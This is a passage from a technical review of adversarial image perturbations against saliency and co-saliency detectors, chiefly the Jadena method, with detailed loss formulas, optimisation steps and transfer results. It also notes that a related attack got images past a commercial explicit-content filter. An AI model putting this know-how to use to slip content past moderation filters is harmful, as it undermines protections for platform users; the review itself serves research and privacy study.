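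The offsets also restore much of the freedom that the polynomial took away. Each pixel has two offsets, or 100,352 numbers for the image above, so the polynomial no longer guarantees a smooth result. Tian and colleagues allow less bending by using a coarse grid of control points, and the fineness of the grid hardly affected their results. Their attack fooled ResNet50, the classifier used to compute it, on 37.97% of X-rays with a 4 by 4 grid and 38.34% with a 16 by 16 grid. The polynomial may therefore account for most of Jadena's effect too, though X-ray classification is a very different task, and Gao and colleagues do not test Jadena without offsets.

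### The two smoothness penalties

To keep the exposure natural, Jadena subtracts two penalties from the quantity that it maximises:

J_smooth = −λ_b · ‖log θₑ‖² − λ_s · ‖∇U‖²

- **The exposure penalty** adds up the squared log exposure over all pixels. It is zero when the exposure is 1 everywhere, and it treats doubling and halving a pixel value equally, at about 0.48 each. It limits how much the exposure changes, and not only how abruptly.
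- **The offset penalty** adds up the squared differences between the offsets of neighbouring pixels, where U is the map of all the offsets. If every pixel has the same offset, the penalty is zero, because the exposure pattern simply slides across the image. A single pixel with a different offset from its neighbours raises the penalty, and it might also show up as a bright or dark dot.

Neither penalty sets a fixed limit on the exposure, which can become as strong as the attack needs if the gain outweighs the penalty. Only the noise has a hard bound, of 16 levels, and the exposure can change a pixel value by far more. Comparing full Jadena with a noise-only attack at ε = 16 therefore does not hold attack strength equal, so Gao and colleagues also run Jadena without exposure for a fairer comparison.

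### Flattening the features of one image

Jadena needs a loss that does not depend on a CoSOD detector, so Gao and colleagues use ResNet50, a widely used pretrained image classifier. They run the image through its first three stages and try to make the features at each stage as uniform as possible across the picture. If the object's features match the background's, a detector that relies on similar features should struggle to tell the two apart.

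Suppose one feature map, or channel, has just four positions, two on the object and two on the background:

- Before the attack, the values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5, and each differs from it by 0.4, so the standard deviation is 0.4.
- After the attack, the values are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.1.

The loss takes the standard deviation of each channel, averages it over the channels in a stage, and averages the result over the three stages:

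J_cons = −average over stages of [average over channels of the standard deviation]

Maximising this expression lowers the spread of the features.

Gao and colleagues call these features "high-level", but also say the method takes little computation because it uses only "several shallow layers" of the classifier. The second description fits better, since the attack leaves out the deepest stage of ResNet50, where the features are closest to whole object categories. The attack probably flattens features for texture and object parts more than those for whole objects such as dogs.

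*Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack, Dispersion Reduction, that also lowers the standard deviation of features in a pretrained classifier, but it uses a single layer and only adds noise. Lu and colleagues compare it to lowering a photograph's contrast until the objects are hard to make out. They found that middle layers worked best. In early layers, the limit on the noise left little room to reduce the spread, and in layers near the output, the spread was already small.

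They also explain why flat features should harm many tasks. A later layer typically computes a weighted sum of features and responds strongly when its weights match the pattern of the features. In the example above, weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1 give a response of 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.6 before the attack and 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 after it. The response falls to a quarter of its original value, as does the standard deviation.

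But the argument depends on the weights. If all four weights are 1, the response is 2.0 both before and after the attack. Flattening removes information about differences between positions but can leave a feature's overall level unchanged.

The loss has two other limitations as a way to hide an object:

- **It contains no information about where the object is.** A channel with values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 also has a standard deviation of 0.4, because the order of the values does not matter. Jadena may therefore use some of its limited noise to flatten contrasts within the background.
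- **It does not favour a blank map.** The features become equally uniform if the object comes to resemble the background or the background comes to resemble the object. In the latter case, a detector might mark the whole picture.

### Flattening features across a group

Even if an object no longer stands out in its own image, comparing it with other images may reveal it. Suppose the channel in the example responds to fur, and the other images in the group show dogs. After the attack, the object scores 0.6 for fur and the background 0.4. The difference is small, but the object still matches the dogs in the other images better than the background does.

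A uniform image can also match the group too well. If the attack pushes all four values to 0.9, the standard deviation is zero, but every part of the image has the same strong fur response as the dogs, so a CoSOD network might mark the whole image as co-salient.

Gao and colleagues therefore calculate the spread over several images together. They join the feature maps of the altered target image and some reference images end to end within each channel. For example, four maps of 11 by 11 positions with 256 channels become one map of 44 by 11 positions with the same number of channels. The loss is the same as before, except that each standard deviation now covers 484 positions instead of 121. The attack changes only the target image, so the features of the reference images stay fixed.

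The table shows the effect with one reference image, whose four values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Values in the target image | Standard deviation in the target alone | Standard deviation in both images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 (no attack) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 |

The single-image loss rates the last two rows as equally good. The group loss rates the last row as better, because its values are closer to the average of the reference image. For two images of equal size, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the combined map is

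(v₁ + v₂) / 2 + (m₁ − m₂)² / 4

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances within the two images and m₁ and m₂ are their means. The reference image fixes v₂ and m₂. The attack can therefore do two things: make the target image more uniform, which lowers v₁, and bring its average closer to that of the reference. The combined standard deviation cannot fall below 0.28 in this example, however strong the attack is.

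The group loss pulls every channel towards the group's average, including channels unrelated to what the images have in common, so it does not identify the shared object.

### Three variants and how Jadena computes them

Gao and colleagues test three variants of Jadena, which differ in the reference images.

| Variant | Reference images | Weight of the exposure penalty (λ_b) |
|---|---|---|
| Single | None | 0.5 |
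| Group | Other images from the same group | 0.01 |
| Augment | Four copies of the original: flipped, mirrored, rotated left and rotated right | 0.01 |

The augment variant is the most practical, since it needs only the photograph. Gao and colleagues report that it performs about as well as the group variant, which suggests that an attacker does not need to see the other images.

The reason the copies help is less clear. Rotating an image moves its features to new positions, but the standard deviation ignores position. If a rotated copy gave exactly the same feature values in a different order, its mean and variance would match those of the original, and its only new effect would be to keep each channel's average near its original value. In practice, the values differ somewhat because many channels respond to edges in a particular direction. Even so, the copies add no information about the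 shared object.

The augment variant's advantage over the single variant may come partly from its exposure penalty, which has a weight 50 times smaller. Some reduction makes sense because the target is only one of five images in the combined map, so changes to it have roughly a fifth of their usual effect on the variance. But a fiftyfold reduction is much larger than that, and it lets the augment variant use stronger exposure. Comparing the variants with suitably matched penalties would show how much the references contribute.

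All three variants combine the feature loss with the smoothness penalties and optimise the exposure coefficients, the offsets and the noise at the same time. The calculation works as follows:

1. Set all the coefficients, offsets and noise values to zero, so that the altered image equals the original.
2. Build the altered image from the current exposure and noise.
3. Run the altered image and any reference images through the first three stages of ResNet50.
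4. Calculate the feature loss and the two penalties.
5. Find the gradient with respect to the coefficients, offsets and noise, and update all three with MI-FGSM, the momentum method described earlier.
6. Keep the noise within 16 levels, and repeat from step 2 until 20 steps are complete.

The step sizes are 0.1 for the coefficients and 0.01 for the offsets. The offsets cannot change in the first step because the coefficients are all zero. The polynomial is then flat, so moving a pixel to a different position on it makes no difference until the coefficients change.

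The number of steps also limits the exposure, but only very loosely. The constant coefficient could reach 2 after 20 steps of 0.1, which alone would multiply every pixel value by about 7.4, so the exposure penalty has to prevent such extreme changes.

### What the method assumes

Unlike the direct attack, Jadena needs no CoSOD network, correct mask or saliency map for the original image. Its single and augment variants do not use the rest of the group either, so the owner of a photograph can compute the change once, even if the group later grows. This does not ensure that the altered image stays hidden in every group, which would have to be tested separately.

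The method still assumes that making an image uniform for ResNet50 also makes it more uniform for the detector. This is plausible for the two deep CoSOD detectors that Gao and colleagues attack.

- **GICD** uses VGG-16, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, to form the consensus for a group. Zhang and colleagues write that the encoder for the individual maps shares the same fixed parameters. GICD therefore sees both the individual image and the group through the features of an ImageNet classifier.
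- **GCAGC** also starts from a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, according to *Adaptive Graph Convolutional Network with Attention Graph Clustering for Co-saliency Detection* (2020), but it then trains for 100,000 iterations on the COCO dataset and another 10,000 on a saliency dataset. Its features may have moved further from those of a classifier. Gao and colleagues use a version with a different backbone, HRNet, so their results are not a direct test of the VGG-16 version.

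Neither detector uses ResNet50, so Jadena has to work on a different architecture. But the architectures are trained similarly, and the attack is black-box only in that it does not use the target's weights. The attacker still makes an informed guess about where those weights came from.

CBCD is a useful contrast because it has no neural network features to flatten. Gao and colleagues find that it is much more sensitive to exposure than to noise, while the deep detectors are more sensitive to noise. This fits the assumption, because noise computed on ResNet50 seems to mislead other networks through their shared features, whereas exposure can mislead CBCD by changing the colours it measures.

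Lu and colleagues suggest that different vision networks have similar features in their early layers. They used classifiers to compute the Dispersion Reduction attack, then tested the altered images on semantic segmentation networks. The attack lowered the networks' mean IoU to 20.0 out of 100, averaged over all the experiments, while the best older attack lowered it to 25.9. The perturbation bound was 16, the same as for Jadena's noise. The result supports the idea that flat features affect pixel-by-pixel tasks, although all the segmentation networks had a ResNet-101 backbone, which is closely related to one of the three classifiers used to compute the attack.

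The assumption is weaker for detectors whose features come from other kinds of training. Some newer CoSOD systems, such as TF-SSD, build on general-purpose vision networks. An image that has uniform features in an ImageNet classifier may not have uniform features in these networks.

### Keeping personal photographs from automatic extraction

Gao and colleagues want to let people make their photographs "undiscoverable" by CoSOD software before sharing them, while the pictures still look normal to friends. The augment variant suits this purpose well because someone who uploads a photograph usually cannot control which software processes it or which other pictures the software compares it with.

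How much privacy this provides depends on what someone wants to do with the photograph. Hiding an object from CoSOD spoils the object's mask, but a person looking at the photograph can still recognise everyone in it, and other software might too. Gao and colleagues do not test whether Jadena stops face recognition or whether it survives the compression that many websites apply to uploaded photographs.

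Someone who protects only some of their photographs may still reveal what the collection is about. Zhu and colleagues used a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from descriptions, to learn what the images in a group had in common. In one example, two of the five images carried Jadena's changes. The model still generated a picture of the shared object, a piano, similar to the one it produced from a group with no altered images. The three unaltered images may have provided most of the information, so the example does not show that a fully protected collection would be just as easy to analyse.

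The same kind of alteration can also help people evade legitimate checks. Lu and colleagues motivate Dispersion Reduction with the example of criminals trying to get banned images past content filters, and they tested it on Google's commercial system for detecting explicit content. When they altered images using VGG-16, the system gave the same decision as before only 35% of the time.

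## What the co-saliency experiments found

Gao and colleagues tested Jadena on four datasets (Cosal2015, iCoseg, CoSOD3k and CoCA) against four detectors: the deep CoSOD networks GICD and GCAGC, the colour-histogram method CBCD, and the deep SOD network PoolNet. Although PoolNet processes each image separately, Gao and colleagues treat it as a CoSOD method because it performs well enough on CoSOD datasets.

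The augment variant needs only the photograph itself. On Cosal2015, it raised the success rate from 23.5% to 68.9% for GICD, from 18.8% to 51.5% for GCAGC, from 26.3% to 60.1% for PoolNet, and from 95.0% to 98.2% for CBCD.

On unaltered images, the success rate is the detector's own failure rate, so the attack accounts only for the increase above that rate, which is about 45 percentage points for GICD, 33 for GCAGC, 34 for PoolNet and 3 for CBCD.

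On difficult datasets, though, the rise in failure rate can understate the attack's effect. GICD already fails on 66.8% of unaltered CoCA images, and Jadena raises this by only 17 points, to 83.6%. But the share of images GICD handles correctly falls from 33.2% to 16.4%, a loss of about half. The last column of the table gives this proportional loss for the three deep detectors. It is a net figure, since an attack may occasionally improve a map.

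| Detector | Dataset | Success rate, no attack | Success rate, Jadena | Correct results lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GICD | Cosal2015 | 23.5% | 68.9% | 59% |
| GICD | CoSOD3k | 35.6% | 77.4% | 65% |
| GICD | CoCA | 66.8% | 83.6% | 51% |
| GCAGC | Cosal2015 | 18.8% | 51.5% | 40% |
| GCAGC | CoSOD3k | 30.0% | 63.6% | 48% |
| GCAGC | CoCA | 60.6% | 78.8% | 46% |
| PoolNet | Cosal2015 | 26.3% | 60.1% | 46% |
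| PoolNet | CoSOD3k | 36.7% | 71.9% | 56% |
| PoolNet | CoCA | 72.6% | 82.7% | 37% |

Jadena did worst against GCAGC on iCoseg, where the success rate rose only from 19.9% to 37.3%. For PoolNet on the same images, it rose from 22.9% to 57.9%. The images in an iCoseg group come from the same scene, so the unaltered images may give GCAGC strong evidence about what the object looks like, which PoolNet can't use.

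### What happens to the maps

On Cosal2015, Jadena cuts GICD's F-measure from 0.780 to 0.375 but lowers AP only from 0.860 to 0.702. Since AP depends only on how the pixels are ranked, this suggests that many objects fade in the saliency map while their pixels still rank above most of the background. A lower threshold might recover some of these objects.

This reading assumes a fixed threshold, since an adaptive one would fall as the map fades. Gao and colleagues don't state which they used, but the scores for CBCD suggest it was fixed. On unaltered Cosal2015 images, CBCD has an AP of 0.605 but an F-measure of 0.153. Its maps apparently rank the pixels fairly well, but few values are high enough to pass the threshold. The 95.0% failure rate may therefore reflect the choice of threshold as much as the quality of the detector.

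### How much the group matters

PoolNet processes each image separately from the rest of its group, yet it loses about as many correct results under Jadena as GCAGC does. Much of Jadena's effect must therefore come from making the object stand out less within the single image.

The results for the three variants of the attack, which differ in their reference images, support this.

| Success rate on Cosal2015 | GICD | GCAGC | PoolNet |
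|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 68.6% | 48.7% | 55.4% |
| Group | 68.5% | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Augment | 68.9% | 51.5% | 60.1% |

Reference images make no real difference for GICD, but they add about 3 points for GCAGC and 5 for PoolNet. PoolNet ignores the group, so an attack cannot gain anything against it by hiding what the images have in common. The improvement against PoolNet must have another cause, and a likely one is the much weaker exposure penalty in the group and augment variants.

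The results therefore do not show that the loss designed against co-saliency works for the reason that Gao and colleagues give.

### Noise, exposure and both together

Gao and colleagues tested exposure and noise separately in the augment variant to find out what each contributes. On Cosal2015, exposure alone raised the success rate for GICD from 23.5% to 32.3%, noise alone raised it to 52.6%, and both together raised it to 68.9%.

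| Detector and dataset | No attack | Exposure only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GICD, Cosal2015 | 23.5% | 32.3% | 52.6% | 68.9% |
| GCAGC, CoSOD3k | 30.0% | 31.4% | 50.7% | 63.6% |
| PoolNet, CoSOD3k | 36.7% | 47.6% | 55.2% | 71.9% |
| CBCD, iCoseg | 77.6% | 94.3% | 79.2% | 90.5% |

Noise accounts for most of the attack's effect on the deep networks, but exposure helps more when added to noise than it does alone. Against GCAGC on CoSOD3k, exposure adds 1.4 points alone and 12.9 points when added to noise.

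Changing the exposure may help the attack by reducing the contrast that the noise has to overcome. Suppose an object has a brightness of 160 and its background 120. If the noise can change each pixel by at most 16, it can lower the object to 144 and raise the background to 136, leaving a difference of 8. If the attack first darkens both by a quarter, to 120 and 90, the difference is only 30, and the same noise can remove it entirely. Jadena works on a classifier's features rather than directly on brightness, so the real process is more complicated. Exposure and noise together also alter the image more than either does alone, which might be enough to explain the result.

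CBCD shows the opposite pattern on iCoseg, where exposure alone lowers its F-measure from 0.447 to 0.136 and noise alone lowers it only to 0.431. The other three datasets are not a useful test of the attacks on CBCD, because it fails on more than 95% of their unaltered images.

The reason is probably that CBCD matches objects by colour. Noise moves some pixel values up and others down by at most 16 levels, so the overall colour of an object hardly changes. Exposure moves every pixel in a region in the same direction. Suppose a histogram sorts red values into bins 32 levels wide, and a football shirt has a red value of 200. Noise leaves the shirt's pixels in the same bin or the one next to it. An exposure of 0.6 lowers the value to 120, three bins away, and the shirt no longer matches the same shirt in the other pictures.

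Adding noise weakens the attack on CBCD, from 94.3% to 90.5%. Jadena probably relies less on exposure, which is penalized, when it can also use noise to flatten the classifier's features.

### Comparison with white-box attacks

Gao and colleagues compared Jadena with standard noise attacks under the same noise bound. They computed the standard attacks on GICD with full access to its weights. The table gives success rates on Cosal2015. The I-FGSM and MI-FGSM results use the binary cross-entropy loss.

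| | GICD | GCAGC | PoolNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 23.5% | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| Random noise | 23.7% | 23.2% | 28.4% |
| I-FGSM on GICD | 72.9% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| MI-FGSM on GICD | 67.0% | 39.8% | 33.8% |
| Jadena, noise only | 52.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |
| Jadena, noise and exposure | 68.9% | 51.5% | 60.1% |

I-FGSM does best against GICD, the network used to compute it, but it has little effect on GCAGC and almost none on PoolNet. Jadena comes within 4 points of I-FGSM on GICD without using GICD's weights, and it does far better on the other two networks. Jadena is the better choice for someone sharing a photograph, because they seldom know which detector will process it.

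Jadena's advantage is smaller when it uses only noise, under the same bound as the other attacks. It still beats them on PoolNet but does slightly worse than MI-FGSM on GCAGC (38.2% against 39.8%). Its lead on GCAGC therefore depends on adjusting the exposure, not on choosing the noise better.

The comparison also leaves out Dispersion Reduction, an earlier attack by Lu and colleagues that reduces the variation in a classifier's features using only added noise. Including it would show how much Jadena adds to that idea.

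I-FGSM and Jadena have similar success rates on GICD but seem to spoil the maps differently. I-FGSM raises MAE from 0.084 to 0.334, while Jadena raises it only to 0.175. CBCD has an MAE of about 0.24 after the attack, and its F-measure of 0.075 suggests that its maps are nearly empty, so a blank map would probably have a similar MAE on this dataset. I-FGSM pushes GICD's MAE well above that level, so it must make GICD mark a lot of background as co-salient.

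A likely explanation is in the code for Jadena, a copy of which is on uithub, a site that shows software projects as plain text. Its loss functions for attacks on a detector compare the saliency map with the inverse of the correct mask. If Gao and colleagues used these functions for the white-box attacks, those attacks were designed to make GICD mark the background and leave out the object. Jadena's lower MAE is closer to what someone hiding an object would want, though it could also come from maps that are only partly wrong.

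### Image quality

A photograph must still look good after the attack to be worth sharing, so Gao and colleagues varied the noise bound and the exposure penalty and plotted the success rate against BRISQUE, an automatic image-quality score. At similar quality, Jadena succeeds about as often as MI-FGSM against GICD, but less often than I-FGSM. Against GCAGC and PoolNet, it succeeds more often than most of the noise attacks.

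BRISQUE scores an altered picture without comparing it with the original. It measures how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels and converts the result to a score fitted to people's ratings of distorted photographs. It first adjusts for the average brightness and contrast around each pixel. A smooth change in exposure mostly changes these two quantities, so BRISQUE probably registers Jadena's noise much more than its exposure. A viewer might notice a bright patch that hardly affects the score.

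The score also does not measure whether people would suspect that someone had altered the picture, or whether they would still recognise the object at once. Gao and colleagues did not test either with viewers. They print 18 altered images in mixed order, six of them made with Jadena, and judge the changes in their own to be as hard to notice as those in the rest. They argue that a viewer would not normally have the original for comparison. That is reasonable for a photograph shared online, where odd lighting matters only if it looks unnatural.

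The exposure is smoother in the released code than in the paper's formula. The paper gives every pixel its own offset, but the code on uithub sets one offset for each block of 8 by 8 pixels and interpolates between them. A 224 by 224 image therefore has 784 pairs of offsets instead of 50,176, which gives the attack much less freedom to create speckle.

### Growing groups and unaltered images

Gao and colleagues predict that white-box noise has a weakness when a group gains new photographs, but they tested only fixed groups. Those results show no sign of the weakness, since I-FGSM, a white-box attack, was the most successful against GICD. A direct test would compute both attacks for a group, add new photographs and measure the success rates again.

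The experiments provide indirect evidence that Jadena does not depend on a particular group, since every group tested is new to the augment variant. But each altered photograph appears in only one group.

Gao and colleagues also do not say whether they used Jadena to alter one image at a time in each test group, leaving the others unchanged, or all of them together, and the released code contains no evaluation script. The task calls for altering one image, and altering several could also damage the consensus that the detector extracts from the group.

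To test their defence, CosalPure, Zhu and colleagues applied the augment variant of Jadena to the first half of each image group and left the other half unaltered. They ran GICD, GCAGC and PoolNet, and also reported results for each half separately before applying any defence. They did not report how the detectors perform on the same halves without an attack, but results from Gao and colleagues give a rough baseline. The table shows the share of Cosal2015 images on which each detector fails.

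| Images scored | GICD | GCAGC | PoolNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, none altered (Gao and colleagues) | 23.5% | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| Unaltered half of a mixed group (Zhu and colleagues) | 41.2% | 32.0% | 23.6% |
| Altered half of a mixed group (Zhu and colleagues) | 89.5% | 62.6% | 63.3% |

GICD and GCAGC fail more often on unaltered images when the other images in the group are attacked, by 18 and 13 percentage points respectively. PoolNet serves as a control because altered images cannot affect its maps for the others. Its failure rate stays about the same, so it is unlikely that the unaltered images, which make up the second half of each group, are simply harder. On CoSOD3k, the failure rate again rises by about 11 points each for GICD and GCAGC and falls slightly for PoolNet.

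Jadena's changes therefore probably do affect the unaltered images in the same group. But the comparison combines two studies, and differences in how they ran GICD and GCAGC could account for some of the rise. Scoring the same unaltered images with and without altered images in their group would settle the question.

Such a spread would help someone protecting an album, since the altered photographs would partly protect the others. It would also let someone attacking a system that relies on CoSOD cause errors in images they could not edit. Half a group is a lot to control, though, and neither study tested how the effect changes with a smaller share.

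The detectors also fail more often on altered images in the mixed groups. GICD fails on 89.5% of them, against 68.9% in the results from Gao and colleagues, while PoolNet's figures are close (63.3% and 60.1%). The make-up of the group may explain the difference. An altered image may match the consensus poorly if unaltered images dominate it, but altered images may still match one another if every image in the group carries similar changes.

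### Newer detectors

The detectors in these experiments are older convolutional networks. GICD and GCAGC date from 2020 and PoolNet from 2019. Wu and colleagues compared CoSOD networks on unaltered images using the F-measure at the best threshold. GICD scored 0.834 on Cosal2015 and 0.504 on CoCA, while their own transformer-based network scored 0.882 and 0.599. Someone building a system today would therefore be unlikely to choose the detectors behind Jadena's results, although higher accuracy on unaltered images does not imply resistance to an attack.

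Later work has not gone much further. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues used the same three deep networks, and *Concept Guided Co-salient Object Detection* also included a test with Jadena. No other attack designed specifically for CoSOD appears to have followed.

### Irrelevant images in a group

When an image in a group does not show the shared object, its correct map is blank. Wu and colleagues show examples in which two networks, GCoNet (2021) and DCFM (2022), mark an object in such an image anyway.

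They blame the training data, because a network that sees only relevant images never has to return a blank map. Their remedy, group exchange-masking, works in three steps:

1. Take two groups of five images with different shared objects.
2. Find the image in each group that gives the largest training loss, and swap the two.
3. Replace the correct mask of each swapped image with a blank one, and train the network on the new groups.

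In the paper's examples, the resulting network leaves irrelevant images blank more reliably than DCFM does. The paper shows this only with pictures and gives no scores for mixed groups. On the standard datasets, where every image is relevant, the swaps helped slightly, raising the F-measure on Cosal2015 from 0.876 to 0.882. Wu and colleagues mention defence as a possible use but did not test the network against an attack.

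This weakness is the reverse of the one Jadena exploits, because the network marks an object it should leave out. If a network marks a prominent object even when nothing in the other images matches it, an attacker cannot reliably hide the object just by making the photograph look unrelated to its group. The attack also has to make the object less prominent within its own image, and the results for PoolNet indicate that Jadena does this.

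## Whether an attack on one model works on another

In four studies of SOD networks, attacks computed on a surrogate model ranged from having almost no effect on other networks to eliminating about two thirds of a network's correct results. The results above for co-salient object detection fall within the same range.

### One surrogate and eight networks

Li and colleagues used DSS to compute altered images with a perturbation bound of 20, then ran them through eight SOD networks trained on the MSRA-B dataset. The test images came from HKU-IS.

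| Network | What it labels | F-measure before | F-measure after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSS | Pixels | 87.13% | 51.08% | 36.1 |
| DCL | Pixels | 86.82% | 56.84% | 30.0 |
| RFCN | Pixels | 87.68% | 75.39% | 12.3 |
| Amulet | Pixels | 84.94% | 75.63% | 9.3 |
| UCF | Pixels | 81.64% | 75.03% | 6.6 |
| MDF | Regions | 82.05% | 80.99% | 1.1 |
| LEGS | Regions | 76.39% | 75.43% | 1.0 |
| MC | Regions | 75.31% | 74.65% | 0.7 |

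MDF, LEGS and MC divide an image into regions and estimate how salient each region is. On the altered images, they lose about 1 point or less, and MDF is the most accurate of the eight models. But the approach is slow because the network evaluates hundreds of regions per image.

Li and colleagues suggest that region-based networks resist the attack because the gradients from different regions conflict where they meet in the image. Such conflicts might make a white-box attack on MDF difficult, but they can't explain the results in the table, because the attack used only the gradients of DSS. Perhaps working with whole regions cancels out some of the fine noise. Wang and colleagues give a similar reason in their survey for why older, non-neural methods are less sensitive to random noise than deep networks. Li and colleagues did not compute an attack on a region-based network, so the table does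 not show how such a network would perform in the worst case.

DSS falls only to 51.08%, compared with 0.74% in the white-box test described earlier. That test used a bound of 25, and its networks were trained on HKU-IS and DUT-OMRON as well as MSRA-B. If the surrogate here was a DSS with separately trained weights, the first row is a transfer result like the others. That would fit with DCL losing almost as much as DSS.

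In the experiment with the larger bound, the attack did less harm to the two transfer targets. DCL fell from 85.22% to 77.84% on HKU-IS, a loss of 7 points instead of 30, and RFCN fell from 86.94% to 76.58%. The additional training data may have made these networks harder to mislead. Another possible reason is that the attack stops once DSS labels every pixel wrongly, so if it succeeds quickly, it may leave much of the permitted change unused.

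### Small changes and large ones

In their survey, Wang and colleagues used each of three networks as both surrogate and target. They applied their version of Dense Adversary Generation to 1,800 images from six datasets. The table gives the F-measure at the best threshold.

| Attack computed on | SRM | DGRL | PiCANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.848 |
| SRM | 0.263 | 0.780 | 0.842 |
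| DGRL | 0.778 | 0.248 | 0.844 |
| PiCANet | 0.772 | 0.799 | 0.253 |

On average, an attack computed on a network lowers that network's score by 0.58, while an attack computed on another network lowers it by only 0.03. Mild random noise lowers the same networks' scores by between 0.014 and 0.050, so the transferred attacks are hardly more harmful than noise.

But the changes in this test were tiny. Wang and colleagues report an average size of about 0.0035, less than one level out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change that small can ruin the surrogate's map and still be too weak to affect another network, so the table does not show that larger changes would fail to transfer.

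Wang, Wan and Tang allowed changes of up to 20 levels and found much stronger transfer. They computed attacks on GateNet and tested the images on other networks, with these F-measures on DUTS:

| Network | No attack | ROSA attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GateNet (surrogate) | 0.892 | 0.791 | 0.650 | 0.208 |
| PFSNet | 0.891 | 0.889 | 0.735 | 0.519 |
| PiCANet | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.743 | 0.669 |

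PiCANet's score fell by less than 0.01 under transferred attacks in the survey, but by 0.18 under PGD here. The score of a fourth network, EDNet, fell by between 0.41 and 0.52 under PGD across the datasets, more than that of either of the other targets.

The same study tested transfer between networks that also use a depth map. On the NJU2K dataset, PGD images computed on BBSNet lowered CoNet's F-measure from 0.8946 to 0.7952 and MobileSal's from 0.9356 to 0.7711. BBSNet's own F-measure fell much more.

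PGD does the most harm to every network in the table, but FGSM keeps a larger share of its effect when it transfers. PFSNet loses 65% as much as GateNet under FGSM and 54% as much under PGD. For PiCANet, the shares are 42% and 26%. PGD's repeated steps probably fit the perturbation more closely to details of the surrogate that other networks don't share.

### Jadena on networks for single images

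Jadena computes its changes on ResNet50, an image classifier, so its attack on any SOD network is a transfer attack. Gao and colleagues compared it with noise attacks computed on PoolNet, an SOD network, using the DUTS dataset. The table gives success rates for the augment variant of Jadena and for noise attacks that use the binary cross-entropy loss.

| | PoolNet | EGNet | BASNet | U²-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
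| No attack | 13.7% | 17.5% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Random noise, up to 16 levels | 14.7% | 20.3% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| FGSM on PoolNet | 55.6% | 53.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| I-FGSM on PoolNet | 15.8% | 22.3% | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| MI-FGSM on PoolNet | 93.6% | 57.6% | 31.7% | 33.4% |
| TI-MI-FGSM on PoolNet | 84.7% | 66.8% | 38.8% | 37.0% |
| Jadena | 67.5% | 70.9% | 49.8% | 51.2% |

MI-FGSM is by far the best attack on PoolNet, but it reaches only 31.7% on BASNet, where Jadena reaches 49.8%. Jadena eliminates 65% of EGNet's correct results, 62% of PoolNet's, 47% of U²-Net's and 45% of BASNet's.

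The I-FGSM baseline looks wrong. It has full access to PoolNet, yet it succeeds on only 15.8% of images, barely more than random noise, while a single step of FGSM succeeds on 55.6%. MI-FGSM only adds momentum to I-FGSM, and it is hard to see why that would raise the success rate from 15.8% to 93.6%. I-FGSM also worked well in the same paper's attack on the CoSOD network GICD, where it succeeded on 72.9% of images against 44.2% for FGSM. Either something went wrong in the PoolNet run or the steps of the attack largely cancelled one another out. Either way, the I-FGSM row is little evidence about transfer, and MI-FGSM and TI-MI-FGSM are the better comparisons.

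TI-MI-FGSM smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels before each step. This makes it weaker than MI-FGSM on PoolNet but stronger on the other three networks. Gao and colleagues point out that it leaves coarse, unnatural noise in the picture, which limits its use for photographs.

Jadena beats TI-MI-FGSM by 4 points on EGNet, 11 on BASNet and 14 on U²-Net. But as in the co-saliency tests, the comparison favours Jadena because it can also change the exposure, which added 16 points on GICD. Gao and colleagues give no noise-only result for the four SOD networks, so the lead may come from the exposure changes.

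A transferred attack can also fail to hide much of the object. Under Jadena, BASNet's IoU falls below 0.5 on half the images, but its F-measure is still 0.74. A map that marks nearly half the object and little else can produce such scores, so BASNet may well be finding part of the object in many of these images.

### Why a change might transfer

Suppose an attacker takes one FGSM step on surrogate A and shows the result to target B. For a small step, the loss of B changes by approximately

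ΔL_B ≈ ε · Σ |gᵢ| · sᵢ

where gᵢ is B's gradient for pixel value i, and sᵢ is +1 if A's gradient has the same sign there and −1 if it has the opposite sign. If all of B's gradient entries are the same size and the signs agree on 55% of them, the step has 0.55 − 0.45 = 10% of the effect of a white-box step. At 50% agreement, it has no effect at all. Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey that the gradients of different SOD networks may be orthogonal, which amounts to the second case. They did not measure the gradients. They add that an attack computed on several networks at once might transfer better, but they did not test that either.

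The studies offer three reasons why the gradients of two networks might agree, or why a change might work without such agreement:

- The networks may start from the same pretrained classifier. Most SOD networks take their backbone, the part that extracts features, from a network trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues give this as one reason to expect transfer.
- The networks may have similar architectures. Li and colleagues use this to explain the large loss for DCL, and Wang, Wan and Tang use it to explain the differences between their targets.
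- The attack may disrupt general features that many vision networks rely on. This is the idea behind Jadena.

The ROSA results do not show whether the region-based networks escaped the attack because of their design or because they did not share a backbone with DSS. According to the survey, the five networks that label pixels all have a VGG backbone. Among the region-based networks, MC uses GoogLeNet, and the survey lists no standard backbone for LEGS or MDF.

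A shared backbone cannot be the whole explanation, because DCL, RFCN, Amulet and UCF share a backbone and a training set with DSS but still lose from 7 to 30 points. Architecture does not explain these differences well either. The survey places Amulet in the same class as DSS, for networks that fuse the outputs of several layers, and classes DCL as a hybrid because part of it works on regions. Yet DCL loses three times as much as Amulet. The two may resemble DSS in other ways, but unless researchers define similarity before the test, they can fit the definition to almost any result.

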